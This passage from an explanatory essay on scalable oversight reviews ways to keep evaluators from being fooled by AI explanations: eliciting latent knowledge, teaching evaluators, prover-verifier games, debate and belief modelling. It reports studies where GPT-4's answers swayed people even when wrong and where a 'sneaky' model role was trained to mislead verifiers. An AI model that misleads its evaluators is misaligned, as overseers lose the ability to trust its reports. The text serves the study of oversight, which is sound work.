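AI could instead improve evaluators' understanding until bad explanations no longer convince them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center considered this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. Lang and Forré describe this line of work as building a reporter that people can query for specific information. If AI systems taught people enough to recognise a false report, people could train the reporter not to give it.

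The counterexample to this strategy is a system whose knowledge people cannot learn. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that improve their predictions. It might lead to better predictions than science can, without producing a theory that anybody could teach. For instance, an agent might predict crashes from thousands of faint patterns in memory use, and even the best-taught evaluator would not know all of those patterns.

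Teaching can fail well before that point, especially if the teacher is the system under evaluation. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, people learned to misread buildings from incorrect explanations. Recchia and colleagues found that even well-meant guidance may not help. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer.

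People with the suggestions judged 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without them. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several participants said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. An evaluator who looks up the sawtooth pattern would likewise find nothing to contradict the explanation, because a search would turn up many healthy programs that produce the pattern. In a debate, the opponent would at least be rewarded for finding the exception.

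### Training explanations to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A model earned reward for convincing a smaller verifier model, with correct solutions in a helpful role and with wrong solutions in a sneaky role. The verifier trained on solutions from both roles to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

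As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Throughout training, the method needs correct answers to decide which solutions deserve which reward. The hope is that the model will still write checkable arguments when it works on problems without known answers.

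Kenton and colleagues found it hard to train a related skill, in which a critic leads a fixed judge to the right verdict whether the solution is right or wrong. Rewarded for this, the model learned to convince the judge only slowly, although it learned to give accurate verdicts when rewarded for those instead. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. In another test, they asked the solver to write its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell quickly, so the format was not enough to keep the solutions honest.

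The sawtooth explanation is already short and easy to follow. To be checkable, it would have to include a prediction the evaluator could test, for example that the pattern would continue if somebody cancelled the nightly restart.

### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ in which link of the chain they act on, what they cost and how much they depend on trusted answers.

| Proposal | Link it acts on | Need for trusted answers | Main cost | Where it fails |
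|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Explanation to belief | None for the reward, but some to check that the critic is not misleading the judge | A second role to train and more for the judge to read | The critic persuades too, or only casts doubt |
| Simulated consequences | Belief to rating | None for each job, but the simulator must be right about causes | Building the simulator and running it for long enough | The simulator shares the false belief |
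| Belief modelling | Rating to policy | Accurate knowledge of both the work's features and the evaluator's beliefs | Measuring beliefs repeatedly | Explanations change the beliefs |
| Teaching | Explanation to belief | A trusted teacher, or tests with known answers | Evaluators' time | People cannot learn what the system knows |
| Checkable explanations | Explanation to belief | Correct answers throughout training | A verifier and a sneaky role to train | The habit may not carry over to harder work |

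These methods require extra work from different people. Rahman and colleagues' judging sessions took about 11 minutes each, too long for the millions of outputs that a training run can produce, so human debate judges could supply only a small part of the training signal. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by using a model as the judge, but training took longer. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Belief modelling would add little work for raters once it was running, but nobody has yet built a belief model for free-text explanations.

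Debate and simulated consequences have the most direct evidence, and they could cover some of each other's weaknesses. If two debaters built from the same model both accept the sawtooth rule, neither might challenge it, and a simulator built from that model would make the same mistake. Real outcomes would expose the error in both, and a developer would not need them for every job. The developer could leave a random sample of servers running for a month, withhold ratings until the end, and check whether the restarts favored by both the debate and the simulation also kept the servers up.
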